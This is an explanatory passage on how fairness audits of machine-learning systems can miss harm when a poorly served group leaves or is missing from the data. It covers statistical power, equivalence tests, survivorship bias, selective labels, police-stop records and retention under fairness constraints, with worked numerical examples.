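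Retraining doesn't change this conclusion. In the example with one setting, the gap between the groups more than doubles by round 18, but the weighted violation falls from 0.017 to 0.003.

An auditor can reasonably read the weighted figure as measuring the extra mistakes B's members suffer because the model is less accurate for them than for A. In a population of 1,000, there are 30 extra mistakes at the start and only 2 in round 26. An auditor who cares about the total among current users could fairly call this an improvement, although the total fell because the people suffering the mistakes left.

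*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that weighting a group's deviation by its share of the data violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Under the weighted standard, a group ten times smaller may deviate from the overall rate by ten times as much. With a limit of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass.

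They also object that the metric discourages data collection. A deviation of 70 points counts as 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and as 0.14 when it makes up 20%, so an operator who gathers more records from a badly served group makes the audit harder to pass. Suppression makes it easier to pass, because losing the group's members has the same effect on the metric as never collecting their data. A careful auditor would report the group's share and its unweighted gap separately, so readers can see which has changed.

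### Too few records to detect the gap

Even if an auditor includes B and gives its gap full weight, the sample may be too small to distinguish the gap from chance. For two groups with accuracies a and b and sample sizes n_A and n_B, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n_A + b(1 − b)/n_B )

The margin in this formula depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 700 records from A and 300 from B, the margin is 5 points. With 980 from A and 20 from B, it is 18 points, although the total is still 1,000.

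The next table follows the 90/80 example, assuming that each sample shows the true accuracies. The fourth column gives the test's power, the probability that it finds a statistically significant gap. The last column gives the smallest true gap that the test would find 80% of the time.

| Round | Records from B | Accuracy gap | Power | Smallest gap reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 10 ± 5 points | 97% | 7 points |
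| 10 | 117 | 10 ± 8 points | 74% | 11 points |
| 20 | 39 | 10 ± 13 points | 34% | 18 points |
| 26 | 20 | 10 ± 18 points | 20% | 25 points |

In round 26, four out of five audits would find no significant gap, though the model is as inaccurate for B as it was at the start. A typical audit would also find no significant gap by round 18 of the retraining example. Retraining widens the gap to 19 points, which alone would make it easier to detect, but B has only about 17 records in the sample, so the margin of error is 22 points.

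An operator with many users can measure the gap more precisely by drawing a larger sample, because precision depends on the number of B's records rather than on their share. With 100,000 records in round 26, about 2,000 come from B, the margin of error is below 2 points, and the gap is obvious. Because B shrinks by a constant proportion each round, a sample 100 times as large delays the same loss of precision by only 39 rounds.

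An auditor can also sample B more heavily. If B makes up 2% of 50,000 users, it still has about 1,000 members, and sampling 300 of them would bring the margin back to 5 points. But the auditor has to know each person's group and correct outcome, which can be expensive to establish.

Research suggests that audits of small groups often have low statistical power. In a simulation from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a 15-point gap was statistically significant in about 95% of runs when the affected group had 120 relevant records, but in only 9% when it had five. The same paper also used a standard dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, where an ordinary model produced an average of 0.3 significant violations per audit across about 31 subgroups in 500 test records. It is hard to know how many real violations the other subgroups had.

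Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated this limit for demographic parity. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before an auditor can call the difference significant at the 5% level, because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of refusal would all be refused by luck about 2.5% of the time. If the system refuses half of all applicants, a difference can be significant in a group of ten, but only if at least nine are refused.

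An audit's ability to detect harm to a shrinking group also depends on which statistical test it uses. *FairTree* (2026) reports a simulation with a minority of 50 to 250 people, for whom the model's average loss was higher by a fixed amount. One test kept high power when the minority was only 20% of the sample, while another had low power at every size. In simulations of their tolerance-based method, Tang and colleagues found that a standard t test produced no false positives when the data were skewed. They treat this as a sign that the test is too conservative, which would also make it miss real violations.

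Roy and colleagues tested their audit on synthetic patients with 16 diseases, so they knew which disparities were real. They measured the gaps between groups in true positive rates and false positive rates, and used the larger. This gap averaged 11 points between age groups but was not significant for any disease. The smallest age group had so few positive cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics they tested, the observed gap was smaller than the audit could reliably detect, although several of these gaps were still significant.

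The largest gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance status. The researchers did not test it for significance because they had not set a minimum group size in advance and the smallest combinations had so few patients. Half of the groups in the test data had about 308 patients or fewer. The researchers calculated that even 500 patients per group would give only a 9% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. These numbers describe the audit procedure, not any real hospital.

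Roy and colleagues conclude that a clean result looks the same in the printed output whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. They therefore report the smallest detectable gap beside every estimate. For B in round 26, the entry would give an estimated gap of 10 points from 20 records and state that gaps below about 25 points can't be reliably detected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends something similar and would treat such a group as unresolved.

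That advice is important because the metric proposed in the same work, significant excess, is zero for an unresolved group. For any other group, it is the distance between zero and the nearest end of the confidence interval. With the margins in the table, B's significant excess is 5 points at the start and zero in round 26. A reader who saw only these scores might think the operator had fixed the problem.

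### "No significant gap" is not "equivalence shown"

Failing to find a gap does not certify that there is none. For certification, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes equivalence testing, which is used in drug regulation when a manufacturer must show that a generic medicine works like the original. The test starts from the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the system passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

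The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the verdict is "insufficient information", which Huang and Hooker say does not count as a pass.

With a 5-point tolerance and 1,000 records, the 90/80 model fails at the start because the whole interval, from 5.8 to 14.2 points, is above the tolerance. In round 26, the interval runs from −4.8 to 24.8 points, so the verdict is insufficient information. Even if the sample showed no gap, a pass would be possible only if B had about 110 of the 1,000 records. The rule doesn't recover the lost evidence, but it stops the auditor from reporting that loss as an improvement in fairness.

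Huang and Hooker's audit of 34 car insurers in Illinois shows how much a finding of "not significant" can depend on the margin of error. They tested whether a measure of local risk was partly standing in for the racial makeup of an area. The standard formula gave no significant effect at any insurer, but it overstated the uncertainty because it treated two calculations on the same prices as independent. When they corrected the formula and used the same prices, the standard errors were 92% smaller on average, and the effect was significant at all 34 insurers and large enough to flag at 16. When a group shrinks, the margin of error widens because there are fewer people to measure, so an auditor can get the same reassuring result even with the correct formula.

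Comparing the estimated gap with the tolerance is no safer, because it ignores the margin of error. Zhang and Chu applied a 5-point tolerance, a significance test and an equivalence test to the same models. In one audit, a language model classified 20,000 people as employed or not, and the gap between men and women in positive classifications was 5.7 points, which exceeded the tolerance. When they ran the same model with less precise arithmetic, the gap was 4.2 points, and the model passed. The 95% interval around the first estimate ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the true gap could have been above or below 5. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the less precise version was fairer.

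*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) says that, for readers to judge such a verdict, a report should include the number of people in each group with each outcome, the uncertainty of the estimates, and a margin the auditor fixed before seeing the results. The auditor should also explain any limits that arise from feedback and be free to call the result inconclusive.

Whether a model passes these procedures depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an optimist, who considers a model fair until the data prove otherwise, with a pessimist, who considers it unfair until the data prove that it serves every group well enough. Both compare each group's accuracy with a fixed minimum rather than with another group's accuracy. Suppose the minimum is 85%. At the start of the 90/80 example, B's accuracy is 80%, give or take 4 points, so both reject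 the model. In round 26, B's accuracy is still 80%, but the margin of error has grown to 15 points. The optimist now accepts the model because B's true accuracy could be above 85%, while the pessimist still rejects it.

The pessimist's standard protects B as long as the sample includes someone from B. Once everyone from B has left, the pessimist accepts the model too.

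## How can a group look well served because its worst-served members have left?

In the examples so far, everyone in Group B was alike, so the model's accuracy for B didn't depend on which members had left. Most real groups are mixed. If the members the system serves worst leave first, the model's average accuracy for the group rises, and an audit can pass while the group is still large. An auditor who uses the new average to judge the whole original group, including the members who left, commits survivorship bias.

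### Selection inside a group

Suppose 1,000 people use a model that its operator never retrains. Group A has 700 members, and the model is right 90% of the time for each of them. Group B has 300 members. The model is right 95% of the time for half of them and 65% of the time for the other half, so the group's average is 80%, as before. In each round, each person stays with a probability equal to the model's accuracy for them, and nobody new joins. The table shows the expected numbers.

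| Round | A | B, served at 95% | B, served at 65% | B's share | Measured accuracy for B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 150 | 150 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 630 | 142 | 98 | 27.6% | 82.8% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 567 | 135 | 63 | 26.0% | 85.4% | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 510 | 129 | 41 | 25.0% | 87.7% | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 459 | 122 | 27 | 24.5% | 89.6% | 0.4 points |
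| 5 | 413 | 116 | 17 | 24.4% | 91.1% | −1.1 points |

With a 5-point tolerance, the system fails at the start and passes from round 2 onwards. By round 5, B has about 133 members and still makes up 24% of users, and the model appears slightly more accurate for B than for A. But the model hasn't changed, so it would still be right 80% of the time if it again judged B's entry cohort, which is all 300 people who started, including the 167 who have left.

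The increase follows the rule that governed overall accuracy in the 90/80 example, applied this time within one group. If a is the model's accuracy for a member of B chosen at random, then after one round the group's measured accuracy is

E[a²] / E[a] = E[a] + Var(a) / E[a]

At the start, the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and dividing by 0.80 gives a rise of 2.8 points. If the two halves of B had accuracies of 85% and 75% instead, the first rise would be only 0.3 points. The effect is large only when accuracy varies widely within a group. Group A's figure stays at 90% because all its members have the same accuracy. If half of A had 95% accuracy and half had 85%, A's measured accuracy would reach 91.4% in round 5, and B's 91.1% would still pass easily.

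Stricter statistical tests don't help. In a system that started with 10,000 users, about 1,335 members of B would remain at round 5, enough for a precise estimate. The 90% interval for B's lead over A would run from −0.4 to 2.6 points, and the system would pass the equivalence test that Huang and Hooker propose. It would also satisfy Himmelreich and colleagues' pessimist, who demands proof that accuracy for B exceeds 85%. An auditor who knew what distinguished the two halves of B could test them separately. The 174 members of the badly served half remaining at round 5 would be enough to reveal the problem, but only about 20 would remain by round 10.

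B's share of users is also a poor warning sign. It falls to 24% and then recovers, because the well-served half of B stay longer than A's members do. In round 13 it is back above 30%, even though fewer than one of the original 150 badly served members is expected to remain.

Newcomers prevented a pass in the 90/80 example, but they don't here. Suppose 70 people join A and 30 join B in every round, and B's newcomers are split evenly between well-served and badly served people. The population settles at 700 members of A, 300 well-served members of B and 43 badly served ones. Measured accuracy for B is then 91%, and B makes up 33% of users, more than its 30% share of newcomers. With these numbers, the system could pass an audit every year even though the model is right only 80% of the time for each new cohort from B, because the badly served newcomers leave so quickly that few are present at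 any one time.

The audit result also depends on which predictions the auditor scores. The retention rule in these examples fits people who leave the first time the system gets them wrong. Everyone who remains has therefore received only correct predictions, so an auditor who scores the past records of current users will find 100% accuracy in both groups after a single round, even in the original 90/80 example. Scoring fresh predictions for the same users would bring back the 10-point gap in that example, but not the gap in the 95/65 example, where the people who remain are easier to predict.

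This assumes that the worst-served members are the most likely to leave. If they cannot leave, the audit still includes them. If competitors attract the well-served members first, B's measured accuracy falls and the audit overstates the problem.

### A simulated lender

In the workshop paper *Long-term effects of fairness metrics on population dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated loan applicants who can stop applying. They generated 4,000 synthetic applicants to train the lender's model and 1,000 to test it. Each applicant is equally likely to be in the protected or the unprotected group, and has two features, such as a credit score, that help predict repayment. At each of five steps, the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50%.

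The features then rise if the applicant repays a loan and fall if the applicant defaults. Whatever the lender decides, the simulation also adds a fixed amount at each step, 1.0 for the unprotected group and 0.2 for the protected group. So part of the growing difference between the groups comes from the simulation's design and not from the lender.

Each applicant has ten neighbours in a fixed social network, eight from the same group and two from the other, and can see whether the lender approved them. An approved applicant always stays. A refused applicant leaves in any of three situations:

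- The applicant would have repaid, and the lender also refused them at the previous step.
- Among the applicant's active neighbours, the lender refused a larger proportion of the applicant's own group than of the other group.
- The refusal was correct, because the applicant would have defaulted.

Dankloff and colleagues count only the first two situations as perceived unfairness. The comparison in the second situation depends a good deal on chance because it involves just two neighbours from the other group.

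They compared a lender with no fairness constraint to three lenders that were each held to a different one, either demographic parity, equal opportunity or long-term counterfactual fairness. The last requires that an applicant's chance of approval at a chosen future step would be the same if they belonged to the other group. The measure of long-term unfairness in the next table reflects how far the groups' outcomes diverge as the effects of earlier decisions build up, and zero is perfectly fair.

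| Constraint | Unfairness, step 1 | Unfairness, step 5 | Retention gap, step 2 | Retention gap, step 5 | Still applying, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.244 | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 15.0% |
| Demographic parity | 0.270 | 0.610 | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 18.0% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.134 | 0.329 | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 22.4% |
| Long-term counterfactual | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 24.2% |

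Without a constraint, 70.5% of applicants remained at step 2, and the protected group had left much faster. If the two test groups were equal in size, about 57% of the protected group remained, against 84% of the other, a gap of 26.6 points. By step 5 the gap had shrunk to 14 points, but the protected group's relative position had worsened. Only about 8% of its members remained, against 22% of the other group, so they had gone from about two thirds as likely to remain to about a third as likely. Their share of applicants had fallen from half to roughly 27%.

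The retention gap also includes people the lender treated correctly. At step 2 the lender had made only one decision about each applicant, so nobody could have left after two unjust refusals in a row. The 26.6-point gap therefore comes from applicants who left because of what they saw among their neighbours and from defaulters the lender was right to refuse.

Dankloff and colleagues attribute "apparent fairness improvements" in the unconstrained run to survivorship bias. Unfairness in that run still rises at every step, from 0.096 to 0.244, and the improvement appears only in comparison with a second unconstrained run in which nobody can leave. Unfairness is higher in the second run because the applicants who would have left still count. An auditor who returned at every step of the first run would therefore see the system getting worse, though by less than if everyone had stayed. The simulation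 supports the claim that exit can hide unfairness, but it is not an example of a system that starts to pass because people left.

Two of the constraints narrowed the retention gap but produced more long-term unfairness than no constraint at all, so requiring equality at every step may not protect a group. Under demographic parity, the gap also reversed, with the unprotected group leaving faster. The counterfactual constraint produced the least long-term unfairness, which is not very surprising because it comes from the same earlier work as the measure of unfairness. Its accuracy in the last step was 68.3%, compared with 73.4% without a constraint.

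These are preliminary results from one invented population over five steps. Only 150 of the 1,000 test applicants remained at the end of the unconstrained run, perhaps 40 of them from the protected group, and the results table gives no margins of error. Dankloff and colleagues plan to use real data and to vary the size and mix of the network.

### Refused applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

A lender's records can hide poor treatment even if every applicant comes back, because they show repayment only for the people it approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats this as a missing-data problem, known as selective labels, and notes that one response is to train and evaluate the model only on people whose outcomes are known. Courts have the same problem with bail decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with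 Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy among people released on bail may overstate its true accuracy if the people refused bail would not have reoffended.

In the following invented example, the last row of counts is one that no real lender has.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Approved | 100 | 50 |
| Approved and repaid | 90 | 45 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 20 | 60 |
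| **Accuracy among approved applicants** | 90% | 90% |
| **Accuracy among all applicants** | 85% | 67.5% |

The accuracy disparity is zero among approved applicants but 17.5 points among all applicants, because the lender wrongly refused three times as many people from B as from A. Measuring equal opportunity only among approved applicants is even less informative, because their approval rate is always 100%. Among all applicants who would have repaid, the lender approved 90 of 110 in A (82%) but only 45 of 105 in B (43%).

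In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that zero disparity among accepted people does not, in general, imply zero disparity overall. When disparity is measured by equal opportunity, it is zero among accepted people whatever the lender does. They add that a lender that trains its model to minimise the observed disparity may train it to hide the true one.

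Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice called reject inference. The estimates can introduce a bias of their own, and Valdrighi and colleagues derive its size. For accuracy, with gaps measured as B minus A,

observed gap = true gap − (r_B × ε_B − r_A × ε_A)

Here r is the proportion of a group's applicants whom the lender refused, and ε is the average error in the estimates for those people, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Suppose the lender assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted. In the example, r is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and ε is −0.2 for A and −0.4 for B. The term in brackets is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the observed gap is −17.5 + 20 = 2.5 points in B's favour. The lender's assumption counts every refusal as correct, which improves B's result more because the lender refused a larger share of its members.

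Exit leaves an auditor with less data than selective labels do. A refused applicant's row stays in the file with their group, their features and the lender's decision, and only the outcome is blank. The auditor can count the refusals and test demographic parity, which needs no outcomes and fails by 25 points in the example. When someone stops applying, the file gets no new row for them, so even that test misses them. Exit is also the applicant's choice, whereas with selective labels the lender decides whose outcomes it will observe. One problem can follow the other, as when a refused applicant stops applying.

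### Police records and the people who were not stopped

Police records raise a harder problem, because they usually contain only people whom officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if race affects who gets stopped, comparing how officers treated the people in the records will tend to understate discrimination. They divide encounters, meaning all occasions when an officer sees a civilian, into four types: the officer would stop the civilian regardless of race, only if the civilian belonged to a minority, only if the civilian were white, or not at all.

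Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians behaving in the same ways. In each group, 100 people are committing a serious offence, such as assault, and officers stop them all. Another 200 in each group are committing a minor one, such as jaywalking, and officers stop only the minority civilians. Once officers have stopped someone, they ignore race and use force in half of the serious cases and a tenth of the minor ones.

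| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops on record | 100 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 50 | 70 |
| Force per recorded stop | 50% | 23% |
| Force per encounter | 5% | 7% |

Minority civilians are more likely to experience force, and 20 of the 70 uses of force against them would not have happened if they had been white. Yet officers seem harsher towards white civilians when we look only at the records.

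Knox and colleagues show how to correct the comparison. Let ρ be the proportion of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. The extra force per minority stop is then

(minority force rate − white force rate) + ρ × white force rate

with both rates taken from the records. In the example, ρ is 200/300, and the formula gives 23.3% − 50% + 33.3% = 6.7%, which is the 20 uses of force in 300 stops. The records say almost nothing about ρ, however, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere.

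Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. For stops of Black civilians they used a ρ of 0.32, calculated from a study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss that compared stops with earlier arrests. The ordinary comparison implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, while their method put it at 39%. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that one table of other estimates had used 0.35 for Black civilians by mistake, and fixing this changes the numbers only slightly.

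The correction assumes that officers never stop a white civilian where they would let a minority civilian pass, and that force is at least as likely in stops they would make regardless of race as in stops they would make only if the civilian were a minority. It also assumes that encounters with the two groups are comparable once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues don't insist that this last assumption is true, but they argue that the ordinary comparison fails even if it is.

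*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defends a narrower use of such records. Its main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. A researcher who has everything the prosecutor saw can compare similar files and estimate whether race affected the charging decision. This requires "subset ignorability", which means that among arrested people with the same recorded details, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would respond to a file describing the person as Black or as white.

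In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) responded to an early version of this argument, saying that the condition is very unlikely to hold for police stops. For example, officers might stop minority civilians for jaywalking but white civilians only for assault. The two sets of stops would then be comparable only if officers were equally violent towards jaywalkers and attackers, or if separate biases happened to cancel exactly.

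Part of this disagreement is about which question to ask. In the example above, officers treat both races alike after stopping them, so discrimination as Gaebler and colleagues measure it is zero, and a researcher whose data included the seriousness of each offence would correctly find this. The 20 extra uses of force come from the stops. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the records contain enough detail. They plausibly do for a prosecutor who works from a written file. This is much less plausible for an officer whose unrecorded suspicion influences both the stop and the force that follows, and Gaebler and colleagues call police use of force a challenging case.

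Another reply avoids ρ by using data on the wider population. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021) show in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* that effects among stopped people can even have the opposite sign to the discrimination that produced them. They recommend estimating the ratio of the two groups' risks per encounter instead. They get this by multiplying the ratio in the records by a correction factor, which is the odds that a stopped person belongs to the minority divided by the odds that a person in any encounter does. In the example, the ratio in the records is 23.3/50 = 0.47 and the factor is 3, which gives 1.4, the true ratio of 7% to 5%.

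In the New York data, the ratio for Black and white civilians was 1.29 from the records alone and between 13.6 and 32.3 after the correction, depending on the outside data. The range is wide, and the direction of the correction is more believable than its size, because the surveys that Zhao and colleagues used count residents or people who had contact with the police, not everyone an officer sees, and some cover the whole country. The main estimates also don't adjust for where the encounters took place or how people behaved.

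Better data can remove much of the guesswork. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone locations from 222,838 Lyft ride-hailing drivers in Florida. These data record a driver's speed whether or not the police stop the car. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a speeding citation.

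Selection in police records is almost the reverse of exit. The people missing from the records never entered them, many because officers treated them leniently, like the 200 white jaywalkers in the example. The disadvantaged group is over-represented in the data, whereas exit makes it smaller. The missing outcomes are also easier to supply. Knox and colleagues assume that officers used no force on anyone they didn't stop, so a count of encounters by race and circumstances would complete the comparison. A count is not enough when people have left a system, because an auditor who learned that 167 members of B had gone in the 95/65 example would still need to find out, or at least bound, how accurate the model was for them.

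## Does requiring equality at every step keep a group from shrinking?

A group can keep shrinking even if a regulator, to avoid auditing too late, requires the operator to meet a fairness criterion every time it retrains, starting while both groups are still large. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a system can satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity in every round while one group's share keeps falling, because people may be leaving for a reason that neither criterion measures.

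### Equal decisions, unequal retention

Zhang and colleagues use the same model of retention and newcomers as Hashimoto and colleagues, but let the operator set a separate acceptance threshold for each group. The operator picks the two thresholds that make the fewest mistakes about the people present, subject to a fairness constraint.

A hypothetical app that advises people whether they need to see a doctor illustrates how a group can shrink under such a constraint. The table shows its advice to 100 people from each group, with a referral as the favourable decision.

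| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need a doctor | 60 | 40 |
| Need a doctor and get a referral | 54 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Get an unnecessary referral | 6 | 24 |
| All referrals | 60 | 60 |
| Correct advice | 88 | 72 |

The app refers 60% of each group to a doctor, including 90% of the people in each group who need one, so it satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity exactly. But its advice is right for 88% of A and only 72% of B.

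Suppose each group's retention rate equals its accuracy. A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive, which happens at a size of β/(1 − π), where β is the number of newcomers per round and π is the retention rate. Dividing one group's size by the other's gives the limit in Zhang and colleagues' theorem:

N_A / N_B → (β_A / β_B) × (1 − π_B) / (1 − π_A)

If each group starts with 1,000 members and gains 1,000 newcomers per round, A settles at 8,333 members and B at 3,571. B's share falls from 50% to 36% after ten rounds and eventually to 30%, while the app satisfies both criteria throughout. An auditor who compared accuracy would find a 16-point gap at any time, so the problem is the choice of criterion.

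When nearly everyone stays, small differences in retention matter a great deal, because the groups' long-run relative sizes depend on the ratio of their departure rates. If 99% of A and 98% of B stay each round, B ends up half the size of A, although few auditors would worry about a 1-point gap.

Zhang and colleagues note that both groups keep growing in this model. B's share falls because B grows more slowly.

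### How a constraint can speed the decline

The app in the example never changed its advice, but in Zhang and colleagues' model, the operator chooses new thresholds as the groups' shares change, which can widen the difference in retention. Their theorem assumes that when a group's share rises, the operator's new decisions raise that group's retention rate and lower the other's (the "monotonicity condition").

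Suppose the condition holds from each round to the next, and both groups are growing and start in the same proportions as their newcomers. If B's retention is lower than A's in the first round, B's share and retention fall in every later round, while A's retention rises. If the two retention rates are equal at the start, they stay equal.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition holds under demographic parity, under equal opportunity and under a single threshold for everyone, if people leave because of errors and each group's score distribution doesn't change. Their version of equal opportunity equalises the acceptance rate of unqualified people, but they say the analysis is essentially the same for qualified people. The condition also holds if people leave because too much of their own group's help goes to members who don't qualify for it, as might happen with financial assistance.

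The constraint itself can create this feedback. Without it, an operator who may set separate thresholds can give each group its own best threshold, regardless of the groups' relative sizes. Demographic parity links the thresholds, because the operator can't raise one group's acceptance rate without raising the other's. The operator then has to compromise, and the compromise that makes the fewest mistakes overall is closer to what suits the larger group.

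In the next example, 60% of newcomers belong to A and 40% to B. The most accurate policy accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, and its accuracy is 95% for each group. Moving a group's acceptance rate 10 percentage points away from its best rate lowers accuracy for that group by 2.5 points, and moving it 20 points away lowers accuracy by 10 points. Each group's retention rate again equals the policy's accuracy for that group.

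| | B's share | Acceptance rate | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 40% | 60% of A, 40% of B | 95% | 95% |
| Demographic parity, first round | 40% | 52% of each | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Demographic parity, in the long run | 27% | 55% of each | 94.3% | 89.7% |

B loses about a third of its share under the constraint, whereas the shares would stay where they started without it. The accuracy gap never exceeds 4.6 points, so the system would pass both a demographic parity audit and an accuracy audit with a 5-point tolerance.

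Dropping the constraint is not a general solution, because the groups usually differ in accuracy when each has its own best threshold, and the law may restrict separate thresholds in areas such as lending.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified members followed separate bell curves. The average scores of qualified and unqualified members were 19 points apart in one group and 16 in the other, where the scores overlapped more and mistakes were more common. The share of each group's users who stayed equalled the classifier's accuracy on that group. Under each of demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single threshold, the group that was easier to classify eventually made up most of the users, even in cases where the other group supplied more newcomers. A small change in the number of newcomers could lead to a very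 different final mix.

In those simulations, the operator knew each group's true distribution of scores. In another, it had to learn the distributions from the users who remained, and poor accuracy also discouraged new users from joining. The imbalance became more severe because the shrinking group supplied too little data for a good model. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on census income data, but they had to add the retention rule themselves because the data don't follow people over time.

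### Matching the criterion to the reason people leave

Equalised loss, which here is the same as overall accuracy equality, was the criterion that preserved the groups' shares in the main simulations. If errors drive people away and both groups react to them in the same way, equal accuracy produces equal retention. The departure rates in the formula then cancel, and the ratio of the groups' sizes approaches the ratio of their numbers of newcomers.

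Equalising accuracy at every step may not help the badly served group much. Suppose the best achievable accuracy in the app example is 88% for A and 80% for B. The operator can equalise accuracy only by giving A worse advice, so both groups get 80% and each settles at 5,000 members. B now has half the users, but its members get no better advice than they would if the operator did its best for each group. And if B's reputation for being badly served already keeps newcomers away, equalising accuracy preserves that imbalance too.

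Equalising loss also fails to keep a group from shrinking if people leave because the system refuses them. Suppose a lender makes the right decision for 80% of each group, and accepts 60% of A and 30% of B. If 95% of accepted applicants and 70% of refused ones return, retention is 85% for A and 77.5% for B. With equal numbers of newcomers, B's share falls from 50% to 40% although accuracy stays equal. Demographic parity would prevent this if refused applicants in both groups reacted the same way, because equal acceptance rates would then produce equal retention. In Dankloff and colleagues' simulation, where applicants also reacted to their neighbours' refusals, demographic parity did not equalise retention.

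Zhang and colleagues also tested other reasons for leaving. When departures depended on the error rate that their equal opportunity constraint equalises, that constraint was better at maintaining the groups' shares. When qualified and unqualified people each reacted to the errors affecting their own part of the group, none of the four criteria they tested could do so.

They therefore suggest choosing thresholds by their long-run effect. The operator models how people respond to decisions, calculates the sizes at which the groups would settle under each pair of thresholds, and picks a pair that keeps the ratio of the groups' sizes as close as possible to the ratio of their newcomers. In a simulation of this method, the groups' shares were still uneven at first because the method considers only the long run. The operator also needs to know why people leave, which it is unlikely to learn by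 studying only current users.

### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that requires neither a fairness criterion nor group labels, and it prevented the collapse of the smaller cluster in their simulation. Its usual name is distributionally robust optimisation, but "worst-case training" describes it well enough. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the people present. Worst-case training minimises

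max L(θ; Q) over all Q with d(P, Q) ≤ r

Here P is the present population, Q is a reweighted version of it in which some people count for more and others for less, and L(θ; Q) is the average loss of model θ on Q. The distance d measures how much the weights have changed, and the operator sets its limit, r. People for whom the model works badly get more weight, so neglecting a small group raises the weighted loss even if the operator doesn't know that the group exists.

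A group's protection depends on r. One common distance adds up (p − q)²/q over the groups, where p is a group's actual share and q is its share after reweighting. If B makes up 30% of users, r must be at least 0.16 for B to count as half the population. If B has shrunk to 2%, the same r lets it count for at most 17%, and r must be at least 0.92 for it to count as half. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how small a group the method should protect.

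A large r also has a drawback. Without group labels, the method can't distinguish a badly served minority from scattered people whose records are wrong or whose outcomes nobody could predict, so it gives extra weight to both. Once everyone from B has left, the method has no records from B to reweight.

### Retraining that may never settle

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, examine whether such remedies work when the operator applies them again and again. Performative prediction is a framework for models that change the population they make predictions about. If D is the population, the framework represents each round as

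D(t) = T(θ(t); D(t − 1))

where T describes how people respond to the new model. Much of the research concerns how to reach an equilibrium, but Jin and colleagues warn that a group may have left by then.

In their first example, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest one, the model gives everyone the same estimate. Members of group A have the value 1, and members of group B have the value 0. A starts with 70% of the population, and in each round its share grows by a tenth of the difference between the groups' squared errors. If the operator retrains every round, B's share falls from 30% to zero in six rounds.

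Jin and colleagues argue that common fairness methods can prevent a system from settling. In their example of worst-case training, group A has the value 1, group B has the value −1, and A's share depends only on the latest estimate. It is 60% if the estimate is 0.2 and 40% if it is −0.2. When A's share is 40%, the operator weights A as 60% and arrives at an estimate of 0.2. A's share then rises to 60%, so the operator weights B as 60% and arrives at −0.2. The estimate alternates this way forever, and an auditor would find a different group at a disadvantage each time.

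But the cycle depends on the operator choosing the weights that are worst for the previous estimate and then fitting a new estimate to them. Minimising the worst case directly, as the formula requires, gives an estimate of 0. Both groups then have the same loss, no reweighting can increase the average, and each group settles at 50%. The example gives operators good reason to be careful about how they carry out worst-case training, but it doesn't show that the method itself is unstable.

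In a second example with two groups, Jin and colleagues show that penalizing differences between the groups' losses can also change the shape of the training objective so that retraining may not converge. The penalty is zero at two settings of the model, one where both groups have a loss of 1 and one where both have a loss of 9, so the penalty alone doesn't distinguish between serving both groups fairly well and serving both very badly.

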